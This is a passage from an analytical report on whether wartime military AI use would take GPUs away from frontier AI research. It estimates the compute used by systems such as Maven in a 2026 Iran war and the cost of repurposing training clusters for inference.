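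Such measures would cost the labs some of their researchers. In *AI 2027*, a defence contract requires everyone who works on OpenBrain's models to get a security clearance within two months. Some foreigners, people with suspect politics and employees sympathetic to AI safety are sidelined or fired. In the story this is only a moderate loss because AI already does most of the work. A lab that still depended on its staff would lose more.

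Leaders might also take control of the companies. In *AI 2027*, the government prepares to use the Defense Production Act to give the data centres of weaker American labs to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%. The chips would still be used for frontier development rather than by the army, but the weaker labs would stop work, and their different approaches to research would end. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, however, argues that a state project need not follow from Aschenbrenner's premises about the growth and military importance of AI, though it finds those premises believable. The president in *AI 2027* also rejects nationalisation at first, because technology executives warn that it would ruin what makes the companies valuable.

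Belief in AI's power can also lead leaders to slow frontier development rather than protect it. Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make the resulting systems safe. A head of government persuaded by their forecast might also follow their advice, though that would be harder during a war unless the enemy agreed to slow down as well.

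If one side believes that a training cluster will decide the war, the other has a strong reason to destroy it. In *AI 2027*, the White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres after cyberattacks on them have done little serious damage. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) ranks physical attacks, power failures and cyberattacks as the most acute threats to American data centres. It proposes only $2 billion of cyber and physical defences by 2030, compared with at least $500 billion of extra investment in AI computing over the same period. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* imagines leaders who recognise the importance of AI in the middle of a war and respond with secret projects, assassinations and strikes on chip factories and data centres. It suggests that enough mutual sabotage could significantly delay artificial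 general intelligence, even if neither side diverted any GPUs to immediate military use.

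## The case that the two uses would hardly compete

On a third view, the army and the lab mostly want the same thing from GPUs, a better general model, whereas the arguments for diversion and for protection both assume that they want different things. Companies also use so many GPUs for other purposes that a government could supply the army for a long time before taking any from research.

### The army's model is the lab's model

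An army that wanted software to read satellite pictures once had to commission a system for that job. Leading general models now perform as well as purpose-built systems in specialised fields, according to Egan (2025) in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon gives its staff commercial models through a platform called GenAI.mil, which gained 1.7 million users in about six months. *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), also from CNAS, reports that Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, directs defence strategy at Google's public-sector business, so he has a commercial interest in this account.

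The security agencies can't easily build such models themselves. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), writes in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, co-written with Horowitz, that the agencies depend on a technology they did not design and cannot replicate. If he is right, a government that stopped frontier training would also stop its own intelligence software from improving.

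The overlap is closest in cyber operations. A model that gets better at finding bugs for paying programmers also gets better at finding a way into an enemy's network, and the NSA has already used Anthropic's Mythos model. The best closed models have only a short lead in cyber abilities. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, matched the cyber abilities that the best closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. That model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. If American labs stopped training for seven months, an enemy might be able to match their models' cyber abilities by downloading an open-weight model.

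If the leading models stopped improving, followers would have less to copy and would probably take somewhat longer to catch up. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) cites Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them.

All this gives a general a reason to want the next model, but not to leave the lab's chips alone this week, since a GPU can't train a model and translate an intercept at the same time. It also doesn't help research that might pay off in three years, which is as remote from the war as it was under the break-even rule. The third view therefore holds only if there is also enough other computing to cut instead.

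### How labs divide their compute

Labs rarely publish how they use their chips, but there are fairly good estimates for the two largest independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI split its computing power roughly evenly between serving users and research in 2025, after research took the larger share in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference.

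Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, according to its IPO filing. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that less than a third of this went to serving customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or about 27% of the bill. Kahn also reports $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure, which probably includes other costs because it exceeds the whole compute bill.

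| Lab and period | Serving customers | Research and training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | about 40% | about 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | about 27% | about 73% |

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that 9.6% of this went to the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, unreleased models, and generating text to train models on. Two Chinese companies that had to disclose their accounts, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent 12.3% and 22.6% of their research compute budgets on final runs. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they leave GPUs idle more often than final runs do.

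If OpenAI's 2024 proportion still held in 2025, about 50% of its compute served users, 45% went to experiments and related work, and 5% went to final training runs. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, that is roughly 870,000 H100-equivalents for users, 780,000 for experiments and related work, and 90,000 for final runs. These figures are only a rough guide because the calculation mixes data from different years.

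### What would go first

A government could first draw on computing power outside the AI labs. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI cites outside estimates that about half of its AI compute in mid-2025 went to selecting posts and advertisements. That half could supply an army with about a million H100-equivalents.

This reserve of compute outside the labs may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and they have been growing faster than the industry. In Epoch AI's illustration, two labs that start with 20% and grow a third faster than the world each year have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. If a war began in 2030 rather than 2027, there might be much less compute to cut outside the labs.

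A lab would probably cut free consumer use first, then paid commercial use, then experiments, and final training runs last. This order is an inference from what each use earns and how losing it would affect future models. No lab has published a plan for such cuts.

Free use is the easiest to reduce, because a lab can switch free users to a smaller model or limit how many questions they ask. The computing power this frees up would vary a lot between labs. OpenAI serves around a billion people, whereas Anthropic gets about 80% of its revenue from businesses that pay for what they use.

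Cuts to paid use could start with small customers. Anthropic had about 40 million of them in the year to September 2026, and they brought in 26% of its revenue, according to the research firm Sacra. Just over 11,900 large customers brought in the other 74%. These figures don't show how much compute each group uses. A government would presumably also protect some customers, such as arms manufacturers and power companies, whatever they pay.

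A lab would cut experiments next, because that delays future models without interrupting work outside the lab. It would cut final training runs last, because they use few chips relative to their value and produce the model the army is waiting for. A lab can save a half-trained model and resume later, so even a pause would only delay the run, without losing the work already done.

On the rough OpenAI figures, a military demand for 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 11% of the compute that serves users and none of the compute used for research. A demand for a million would take all the compute that serves users and some of the compute used for experiments.

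A company left to decide for itself might make cuts in a different order. Anthropic earned nearly $7 in the first half of 2026 for every dollar it spent on serving customers, while cutting a dollar from experiments would have cost it no revenue that year. A lab short of money would therefore probably cut experiments before it cut service to paying customers.

Nobody ranks the uses of computing power across companies either. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic warns investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent it chips, could put their own computing needs first. SpaceX trains its own models and rents chips to Anthropic in the same data centres, and either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. If the Pentagon took a tenth of Google's chips, Google might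 keep using chips to rank advertisements and rent fewer to Anthropic. Research would then lose computing power while plenty of less important work continued, unless the government set priorities for the whole industry.

### Would lost revenue stop the research?

Customers pay for much of the scaling, so cutting them off to protect research could deprive the research of money. This objection was weaker a year ago. OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion covered only 38% of its $34 billion in costs, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) now puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

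If the government took over chips that serve paying customers, the effect on research would depend heavily on the price it paid. Suppose that Anthropic had lost half of its paid use in the first half of 2026. It would have freed about $1.2 billion worth of compute and lost about $8.1 billion in revenue. The remaining $8.1 billion would not have covered its compute bill, let alone salaries. If the army had taken over the freed chips and paid what the customers had paid, Anthropic would have lost nothing. If the army had paid only the cost of the chips, the company would have been almost $7 billion worse off after six months.

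The bills would also keep coming, because Anthropic owes much of its committed cloud spending however little its customers use, as Kahn reports.

A lab without customers could use its savings to keep its research at its present size through a fairly long war, or to keep scaling through a short one. Mowshowitz reads the filing as showing that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so at that rate the money would last more than three years without any revenue, ignoring salaries and other costs. But its compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and if that continued, the money would run out in a little over 13 months.

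Anthropic might also raise more money. In November 2026 it was offering about 801 million new shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which would bring in $56–63 billion before fees. Lenders have also been willing to fund its growth. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt financing for Anthropic's expansion, much of it arranged before the company's revenue jumped. But these investors expected customers to arrive, and they would have a reason to stop if a war drove those customers away. The government might then have to guarantee the loans.

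### Sudden demand and secret data

Military demand may also peak in the first days of a war, before anyone has agreed on what to cut, but this is a fairly weak objection for chips. Anthropic already has software that assigns its work to different kinds of chips at different cloud companies, so it could presumably move customers around quickly. Even if a lab lent the army every research chip for ten days, it would lose less than 3% of its research time that year.

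The army could also outbid other buyers. Sacra reports that Anthropic blamed a fall in its margins in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute. That sum would rent about 380,000 H100s for three months even at $6 an hour each, twice the top price that Denain and Wu assume for a similar chip. If one company can get that much compute at short notice, a defence ministry probably can too. Another buyer would go without, however, because the market has little spare compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand.

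Secret data is a harder problem, because the American military has traditionally kept it in separate, government-only data centres. A million idle commercial GPUs might therefore be useless for classified work on the first day of a war. Marcuse claims, without giving figures, that defence demand for tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) already vastly exceeds even optimistic forecasts of the government's own supply. He wants the Pentagon to find secure ways of using ordinary commercial data centres instead of building its own.

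His proposal could help or hurt the labs. As long as few buildings have the necessary approval, the army can't make much use of a lab's chips, which protects the lab from diversion. Shared data centres would remove that protection, but they would also let the army use spare commercial capacity at quiet times instead of buying chips that stand idle between crises. Marcuse writes that the Pentagon increasingly competes with the domestic economy for chips, power and data-centre space. That counts against the idea that the two uses hardly compete, even if his proposal would ease the problem.

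### Engineers, and AI that does their work

The same few people may have to adapt a model for the army and build the next one. General models reduce this competition for staff because the army can do much of the adapting itself. GenAI.mil opened 54 days after the order to launch it, and its users have since used tools that need little or no programming to make 100,000 AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a task in several steps). When the army gets the same model as the public on the same day, the lab also has no separate military version to maintain.

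Other demands would take more of the lab's time. Trump's June 2026 memorandum bars companies from disabling, degrading or materially changing an AI system in military use without the government's knowledge and approval, according to Nguyen and Horowitz. Labs replace their models every few months, so they might have to keep old ones running and tested for the military. Teaching a model to understand a rare dialect in noisy radio traffic could also require people who know how the lab trained it. Their time is harder to divide than a lab's GPUs. A government can take 5% of the GPUs and leave the rest working as before, but a person who leads a training run and spends 5% of their time on military work would be distracted from the run as well.

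AI that does AI research might ease this shortage. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning that its AI would improve its AI. If AI could do most of an engineer's work, a lab would lose less when she left temporarily to work for the army.

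But the AI agents that would replace engineers run on GPUs, which the fictional lab in *AI 2027* runs short of. If agents used 1% of a lab's compute and their use doubled every month, they would need 64% of it six months later. Research agents and military analysis both use inference, so the same GPU could run either. A lab would also find it harder to cut experiments once it had served paying customers, because the same chips would be doing its engineers' work. For now, people still choose most experiments and judge the results, so a lab could lose both its chips and its best engineers to the army, and each loss would badly hurt its research.

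## How much computing have recent wars used?

How much a war would set back AI labs depends largely on whether armies need a few thousand GPUs or a million. The wars in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran give some idea of which is more realistic, although the armies involved have published few figures.

### Israel after October 2023

The best evidence on Israel comes from an Associated Press investigation based partly on internal Microsoft data, *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025). It found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI models in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level just before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military's use of Microsoft's servers grew much less, by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The data it stored there had doubled by July 2024 to more than 13.6 petabytes, which would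 fit on about 700 large hard drives.

The investigation gives no absolute amount for AI use, so the 200-fold rise doesn't show how much computing the military used. If the military kept one GPU busy before the war, it needed 200 at the peak, and if it kept 50 busy, it needed 10,000. The slower growth in server use suggests a low starting point, because if AI had already taken up a large share of the servers, a 200-fold rise would have increased total use much more. But the two figures cover different months, so this is weak evidence.

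Most of the known tasks were fairly simple. An intelligence officer told Mednick and colleagues that the Israeli military used Microsoft's Azure cloud service to transcribe and translate phone calls, texts and audio messages from mass surveillance. Analysts could then search the text for people giving each other directions, for example, and compare the results with Israel's own targeting systems. The military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, and OpenAI said it had no partnership with the military. A military can therefore use a lab's model in a war without a contract with the lab.

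The war also strained the military's own servers and made it rely more on outside companies, according to a presentation by its top information technology officer, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky. The military already had a $1.2 billion cloud contract with Google and Amazon, signed in 2021. Israel met the sudden rise in demand by buying more from companies with capacity to sell, and the investigation doesn't mention any customer or research team that lost chips as a result.

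### Ukraine's small chips

AI has powered drone navigation in Ukraine, according to Tech Brew. Much of the AI there runs on the drones themselves, because jamming can cut the radio link to a pilot. A drone's chip is cheap, draws from a few watts to a few tens of watts, and might have a hundredth of an H100's peak computing rate. A million drones would then carry as much raw computing power as 10,000 H100s, but none of it would come from a data centre, and most of the chips would be destroyed on their first flight.

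Ukraine still needs data centres to train the drones' models and to analyse video from the front. There seems to be no public estimate of how much computing this takes. But a model that fits on a drone is tiny by the standards of a frontier lab, and a team can train one on a few GPUs in days. To take invented numbers, a hundred Ukrainian teams that each kept 20 GPUs busy all year would need 2,000. The real total would have to be far higher to make much difference to the supply of GPUs. Armies that want millions of autonomous drones are more likely to compete with makers of cars and cameras for small chips.

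### Maven in the war on Iran

The war on Iran provides the only absolute figures for AI use. Palantir's Maven system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026). Maven also includes generative AI and computer vision that detects objects in images. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a user can choose an aircraft or other weapon for a target, order the strike and watch its effects. Tech Brew reports that about 20 people could do the target identification that took 2,000 intelligence analysts during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

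The campaign hit 13,000 targets in 38 days. At their peak, Maven's users went through about 20 billion tokens in a day, a Pentagon spokesperson said in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*. Peak daily use had risen by 4,425%, so the earlier peak was about 440 million tokens. From one month to the next, classified use rose by only 89% and unclassified use by 38%, so the peak may have been brief, unless the Pentagon measured monthly use in something other than tokens.

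In a June 2026 court filing, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote that Maven's users processed nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, as Terrill (2026) reports in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury*. Stanley also disclosed that the military had used Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as well as Claude. Grok helped American forces hit 2,000 targets in the first four days.

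To estimate how many GPUs a given number of tokens requires, suppose the model uses about 100 billion of its adjustable numbers to process each token. Each number needs one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2×10^11 operations. Suppose also that a GPU has a peak rate of 10^15 operations a second, roughly that of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and averages 30% of that rate. It then does about 2.6×10^19 operations a day.

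On these assumptions, Maven needed about 150 GPUs on its peak day, and processing 2 billion tokens a day takes about 15 GPUs. Even if every day of the campaign had matched the peak, its language models would have needed 1.5×10^23 operations, about 0.15% of the computing needed to train one frontier model.

Token counts don't cover everything that Maven does, since a program that detects missile launchers in drone video may not use any tokens. But video analysis probably wouldn't add much computing. If Maven analyzed 1,000 video feeds at once, at 30 frames a second and a generous 10^12 operations a frame, it would need another 100 GPUs.

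A larger air war wouldn't necessarily need many more GPUs. The campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so the peak day's token use works out to about 58 million per target. This probably overstates the tokens needed for targeting, because people also used Maven for other work. Kane and Chaudhry cite a book on the programme that puts Maven's later capacity at 5,000 targets a day. Handling that many at 58 million tokens each would take about 2,300 GPUs. Striking them would also require enough munitions, and the war left the United States short of those.

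### An illustrative estimate of larger demand

The Pentagon built its AI platform, GenAI.mil, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If 3 million people each used 100,000 tokens a day, the daily total would be 3×10^11 tokens, or 6×10^22 operations, which would require about 2,300 GPUs under the assumptions above. This is a high average, since a power user might use up to 250,000 tokens, according to Breaking Defense.

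If 100,000 intelligence analysts or cyber operators each ran AI agents that used a total of 100 million tokens a day per person, all the agents together would use 10^13 tokens a day and need about 77,000 GPUs. An operator might use that many tokens by having dozens of agents search different programs for flaws all night.

| Case | Tokens a day | GPUs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Maven on the top-secret network, June 2026 | 2 billion | 15 |
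| Maven's peak day in the Iran war | 20 billion | 150 |
| 3 million people using a chatbot heavily | 300 billion | 2,300 |
| 100,000 people running agents | 10 trillion | 77,000 |

The agents need 33 times as many GPUs as the chatbot, despite having a thirtieth as many users, because each user uses a thousand times as many tokens. Chatbot use is limited by how much a person can read in a day, but agents can work without anyone reading most of their output. Military demand for computing therefore depends much less on the number of users than on how much AI each of them leaves running.

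Even 77,000 GPUs would be only about 1.3% of the 6.1 million H100-equivalents that the five largest labs used at the end of 2025, and 4.4% of OpenAI's. If a government took them all from one lab's experiments, the loss would be noticeable, but the lab's research would continue.

However, the estimate for agents could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A model ten times as large would need 770,000 GPUs. If the GPUs averaged 10% of their peak rate instead of 30%, the 77,000 would rise to about 230,000. If the army needed enough GPUs for its busiest hour, and that hour was four times as busy as the average, it would need about 310,000. All three changes together would bring the total to over 9 million, more than the five labs had. The total could also be much lower, because an agent rereads its notes and files at every step, and the computer can store most of the results instead of recalculating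 them. If nine tokens in ten needed almost no computing as a result, the original 77,000 would fall to about 7,700.

Use per person might also grow quickly. If it doubled every month, as OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents recently has, and the computing needed per token didn't fall, demand would grow from 77,000 GPUs to 1.2 million in four months.

Cyber operations would probably drive this growth more than targeting would. An army stops needing new targets when it runs out of missiles, but there is nearly always more software to search for flaws. Searching the same software again with a better model may also find flaws that the first search missed.

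The Pentagon already seems to expect much more demand than the Iran war produced. Its 2027 budget request includes $29.5 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of secure, government-owned data centres and supercomputers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. If half of that went to GPUs at $40,000 each, a price Epoch AI uses in an example, it would buy about 370,000. Departments often request more than they expect to get, and the Pentagon would use some of these chips to train models on secret data. Even so, it probably would not request this much if officials thought a few thousand GPUs would be enough.

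### Did frontier AI slow down during the war?

American frontier development didn't visibly slow. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash six weeks after the April ceasefire. Anthropic's quarterly spending on computing roughly doubled between the first half of 2026 and the third quarter, when the United States and Iran were attacking each other again. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic is also from 2026.

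Epoch AI expected roughly this in April, because the large cloud companies pay for data centres mostly out of their own profits and by issuing bonds. Labs might have grown even faster without the war, but any slowing effect was too small to see against such rapid growth, and there is no sign that military use of their chips contributed to it. On its peak day, Maven used 150 GPUs, about 0.025% of what SpaceXAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

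The government defended a frontier training site in court during the war. In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI for powering Colossus 2, the supercomputer that trains Grok, with 27 gas turbines that had no air permit. The Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, and Stanley's statement supported that request. He called Grok one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work, ESG Dive reports. He argued that shutting down Colossus 2 would delay future versions of Grok and so weaken the Pentagon.

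This fits the view that frontier development and military use hardly compete for computing power. But Stanley was helping to win a lawsuit for an administration that wanted more data centres anyway, and nobody had asked him to choose between training Grok and running it for the troops. His statement also calls inference capacity "a long-term strategic tool", a phrase an official could quote in a later war to justify taking that capacity.

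### War costs and military AI purchases

A war can also leave the armed forces with less money for AI. Lackey (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that this happened in 2026. Military commands buy most of their AI software from operations and maintenance accounts, which also pay for fuel, repairs and training. The war drained those accounts months before the end of the financial year. Lackey discloses that his company, Onebrief, sells AI software for military planning, so it would benefit from the spending he recommends.

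Other reports confirm the shortage. *Military leaders say Iran war costs could lead to cuts* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon was paying for the war out of its annual operations and maintenance budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by July the Pentagon had asked Congress to let it move $4.3 billion from training and weapons purchases to more urgent needs.

In June 2026 the White House requested $87.6 billion in extra funding, including $67.1 billion for defence. Breaking Defense's *White House sends $87.6B supplemental to Congress, with $67B for defense* (2026) lists $21 billion for munitions and $17.3 billion for operations, but no dedicated line for AI software. The closest item was $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy", though the $12.1 billion for classified programmes might also have included money for AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth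 later mentioned advanced computing among the request's purposes, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. CSIS thought the request was unlikely to pass, although Republicans were trying to fund most of its priorities through a separate bill.

Even so, military use of AI grew quickly. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the number of Pentagon staff using commercial AI tools rose from 80,000 in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September. Running the models costs little compared with a war. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, Maven's peak day would have cost $100,000, while the war had cost $37.5 billion by July.

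The shortage probably hurt smaller suppliers more than Palantir. In March, the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme with its own budget, which would give it "stable funding", according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). A command that wanted a new planning tool from a start-up still had to pay for it from the same account as its flying hours.

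Funding for the AI Arsenal is less secure. The administration wanted to pay for it through a budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, and asked for $350 billion for defence in that bill. The House and Senate budget plans allowed only $60 billion, CSIS reports. Congress also funded the government until 11 December with a temporary budget, under which the Pentagon normally can't start new programmes. If the Pentagon doesn't get its own data centres before the next war, it will have to rely more on commercial ones, including those that the labs use.

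### Why a war between great powers could be different

Iran had no means of defeating the United States at home, and the US government never mobilised the economy. Vincent recounts that, around the time the war began, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from national security systems after the dispute over unrestricted use of Claude. A government that feared losing the war would probably have been more reluctant to give up a leading model.

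The Iran figures may also understate how much AI the military wanted, because they measure only what its computers could supply. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called secure computing "a huge challenge", according to Harper. Stanley told a conference in the spring that his biggest fear was no longer the enemy but whether the Pentagon could keep up with demand. If staff had to wait for secure computers, demand was higher than the 20 billion tokens a day they used.

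The main air campaign was also short. Stanley admitted that the Pentagon had underestimated how long earlier wars would last, and he is now working on supply data for fights of 90, 120 or 180 days. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) describes Maven's spread into logistics, supply chains and budgeting. These uses would matter more in a war that lasted years, and they would continue between offensives.

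Israel's use of AI rose 200-fold to a peak in March 2024, before agents could do much useful work unattended. That rise is a poor guide to computing use in a war where each analyst can start dozens of agents.

Israel and Ukraine both believed their survival was at stake, but neither had a leading frontier lab to take chips from. Israel called up engineers as reservists and rented extra computing power from American companies, which were not at war. The United States had the labs, but the war it fought did not threaten its survival. So none of the three governments had to choose between frontier research and national survival.

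A war between the United States and China could force both to make that choice. It would also pit two countries with advanced AI against each other in cyberspace. If one side doubled the number of agents attacking the other's power grid and military networks, the defender might have to double the number looking for the same flaws. Each side's demand for GPUs would then depend partly on how many the other was using. That did not happen much in Gaza, Ukraine or Iran.

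## Can training clusters do military work?

If a war created demand for hundreds of thousands of GPUs, training clusters would be an obvious source because each one has so many. Engineers could probably have such a cluster running finished models within a day, but getting permission to put secret data on it could take more than a year.

### From training to inference

The GPUs in a training run keep exchanging results, and none can start the next step until the slowest has finished, so one slow server can stall the whole run. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a South Korean cluster of 504 Nvidia B200 GPUs in 63 servers, each connected to the others at 3.2 terabits a second.

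To switch a cluster to inference, its operators first save the half-trained model and stop the training program. They then divide the GPUs into groups just large enough to hold a finished model. A server with eight B200s, each with 192 gigabytes of memory, has about 1.5 terabytes. That is enough for a model with a trillion parameters at one byte each, with some room left for the requests it is handling. Each server loads its own copy, so the others keep running if one fails, and a dispatching program shares out the incoming work. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs could run 12,500 copies.

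The fast network between the servers then carries little traffic. At about four bytes a token, the 20 billion tokens of Maven's peak day in the Iran war come to 80 gigabytes. That averages 7 megabits a second over the day, which a household broadband line could carry. A thousand drone video feeds at 5 megabits a second each would need 5 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what one server in Lablup's cluster can exchange with the others.

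Using serving clusters for training is harder than using training clusters for serving. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes companies whose customer-serving clusters may be in different data centres from their training clusters, linked at only 10 to 200 gigabits a second. A lab that lost its training cluster therefore couldn't easily replace it by combining GPUs from several serving sites.

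A training cluster isn't ideal for inference, though. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed can matter more than arithmetic speed. Training sites may also have less backup power, because a training run can resume after a power cut. A commander using the model may not be able to wait for power to return. Software can also slow inference. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026) tested two servers with identical B300 chips, and one took 2.1 times as long to begin answering because it ran a development version of the serving software.

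### Inference inside training

Labs already do a lot of inference during training because they use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training then makes the better kinds of attempt more likely. Each attempt, called a rollout, is inference (SemiAnalysis, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*). Kourabi and Patel (2026) report in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that labs are focusing on using more compute for this kind of training.

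Estimates of the share of time spent on rollouts range from 49% to 87%. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49%, or 58% when the model writes longer chains of reasoning. Gao and colleagues measured over 70%, and *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports 81–87% for its more compute-intensive stage. These were small models on about 16 chips, so the share at a frontier lab might be quite different. Whatever the share, GPUs that do rollouts already run inference software. To give them to the army, the lab would load a different model and change where the requests come from. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of switch takes tens of seconds, which is too slow for a chatbot whose traffic can jump within a second but would hardly matter to an army that wanted the chips for a month.

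The army would still slow the lab if it took only GPUs used for rollouts. Suppose rollouts take 70 seconds of a 100-second training step and the army takes half of the GPUs that run them. The step then lasts 170 seconds, and the lab completes 41% fewer steps a day.

The army might also find spare capacity in the clusters that serve customers. When Gao and colleagues replayed a day of real traffic on eight GPUs, the chips used an average of 18.9% of their computing capacity, because companies install enough chips to handle peak demand. Labs that are short of compute probably leave less of their capacity idle.

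### The cost of a pause

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything a training run needs to continue, including the model's current weights and the run's place in the training data. Large runs break down so often that they would be impractical without checkpoints. Lablup reports that Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training a model on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Leto* (2026) cites a projection that a run on 131,072 GPUs would fail about every 14 minutes.

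Engineers also stop runs on purpose. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,582 deliberate restarts across the company's training jobs in three months, mostly to change code or test new settings. One job ran for three months on 9,600 GPUs and spent 97% of that time on productive work. In tests, saving a checkpoint delayed training by only a few hundredths of a second.

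Restarting training takes longer. The software has to start on every server, the GPUs have to reconnect, and the checkpoint has to load. Just reconnecting 2,048 GPUs can take 1,000 seconds, according to *FFTrainer* (2025). On Lablup's cluster, loading the checkpoint took about 25 minutes. The median interruption there lasted 1.9 hours when software restarted training and 3.3 hours when people did.

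Suppose restarting a 100,000-GPU run takes three hours and a GPU costs $3 an hour. The restart would then waste $900,000. A planned pause loses no other work, because the lab can save a checkpoint just before it. If officials cut the run off without warning, the lab also loses whatever it has done since the last checkpoint. Lablup's cluster saved one about every 2.2 hours, so the average loss would be 1.1 hours, or another $330,000. Over a 30-day pause, the army would get $216 million worth of computing, and the two losses together are well under 1% of that. The lab would be hurt mainly by getting its model a month late.

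Frequent short pauses are much less efficient than one long pause because each requires a restart. If the army took the cluster for six hours every day and each restart took three hours, the lab would lose 38% of its time instead of 25%. After a very long pause, the lab might start over with newer, better methods instead of resuming the run.

Still, diverting GPUs is far easier to undo than converting a radio factory to military production, which requires new tools and retrained workers, then more of both to change back. A leader who expected a short war and got a long one could return the GPUs to the lab. That makes a mistaken diversion less harmful, but it also makes diversion easier to agree to.

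### Which military work suits the chips

Training clusters are best suited to language work. In Zand and colleagues' tests, a server with eight B200s produced about 11,000 tokens a second from Llama-3-70B, an older Meta model, or about 950 million a day. At that rate, 21 servers with a total of 168 GPUs could have handled Maven's peak day. The earlier estimate, which assumed a larger model on older chips, was 150. The B300, a newer version of the same chip with more memory, was about 20% slower at this task.

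Language models can also search software for flaws, but they need ordinary computers to run the programs they examine. Labs that use reinforcement learning to teach models programming already have such computers alongside their GPUs. A cluster set up for that training could therefore search military or enemy software for flaws with fairly few changes.

The speed of image analysis depends more on the chip. Many image-recognition programs use convolutional networks, an older design that scans a picture for small patterns. Zand and colleagues ran a common one, ResNet-50, on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Eight B200s handled 110,700 pictures a second, while eight B300s handled only 35,600. A high-definition video frame has about 41 times as many pixels, so analysing a thousand drone feeds at 30 frames a second would take roughly 90 B200s or 280 B300s, and more with a more demanding program. On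 a newer type of image model, a vision transformer, the B300 was 21% faster than the B200. On the convolutional network where it lagged furthest, the B300 drew only 36% of its rated power, which suggests that it does badly when a program consists of many small operations. Better software may fix part of this problem.

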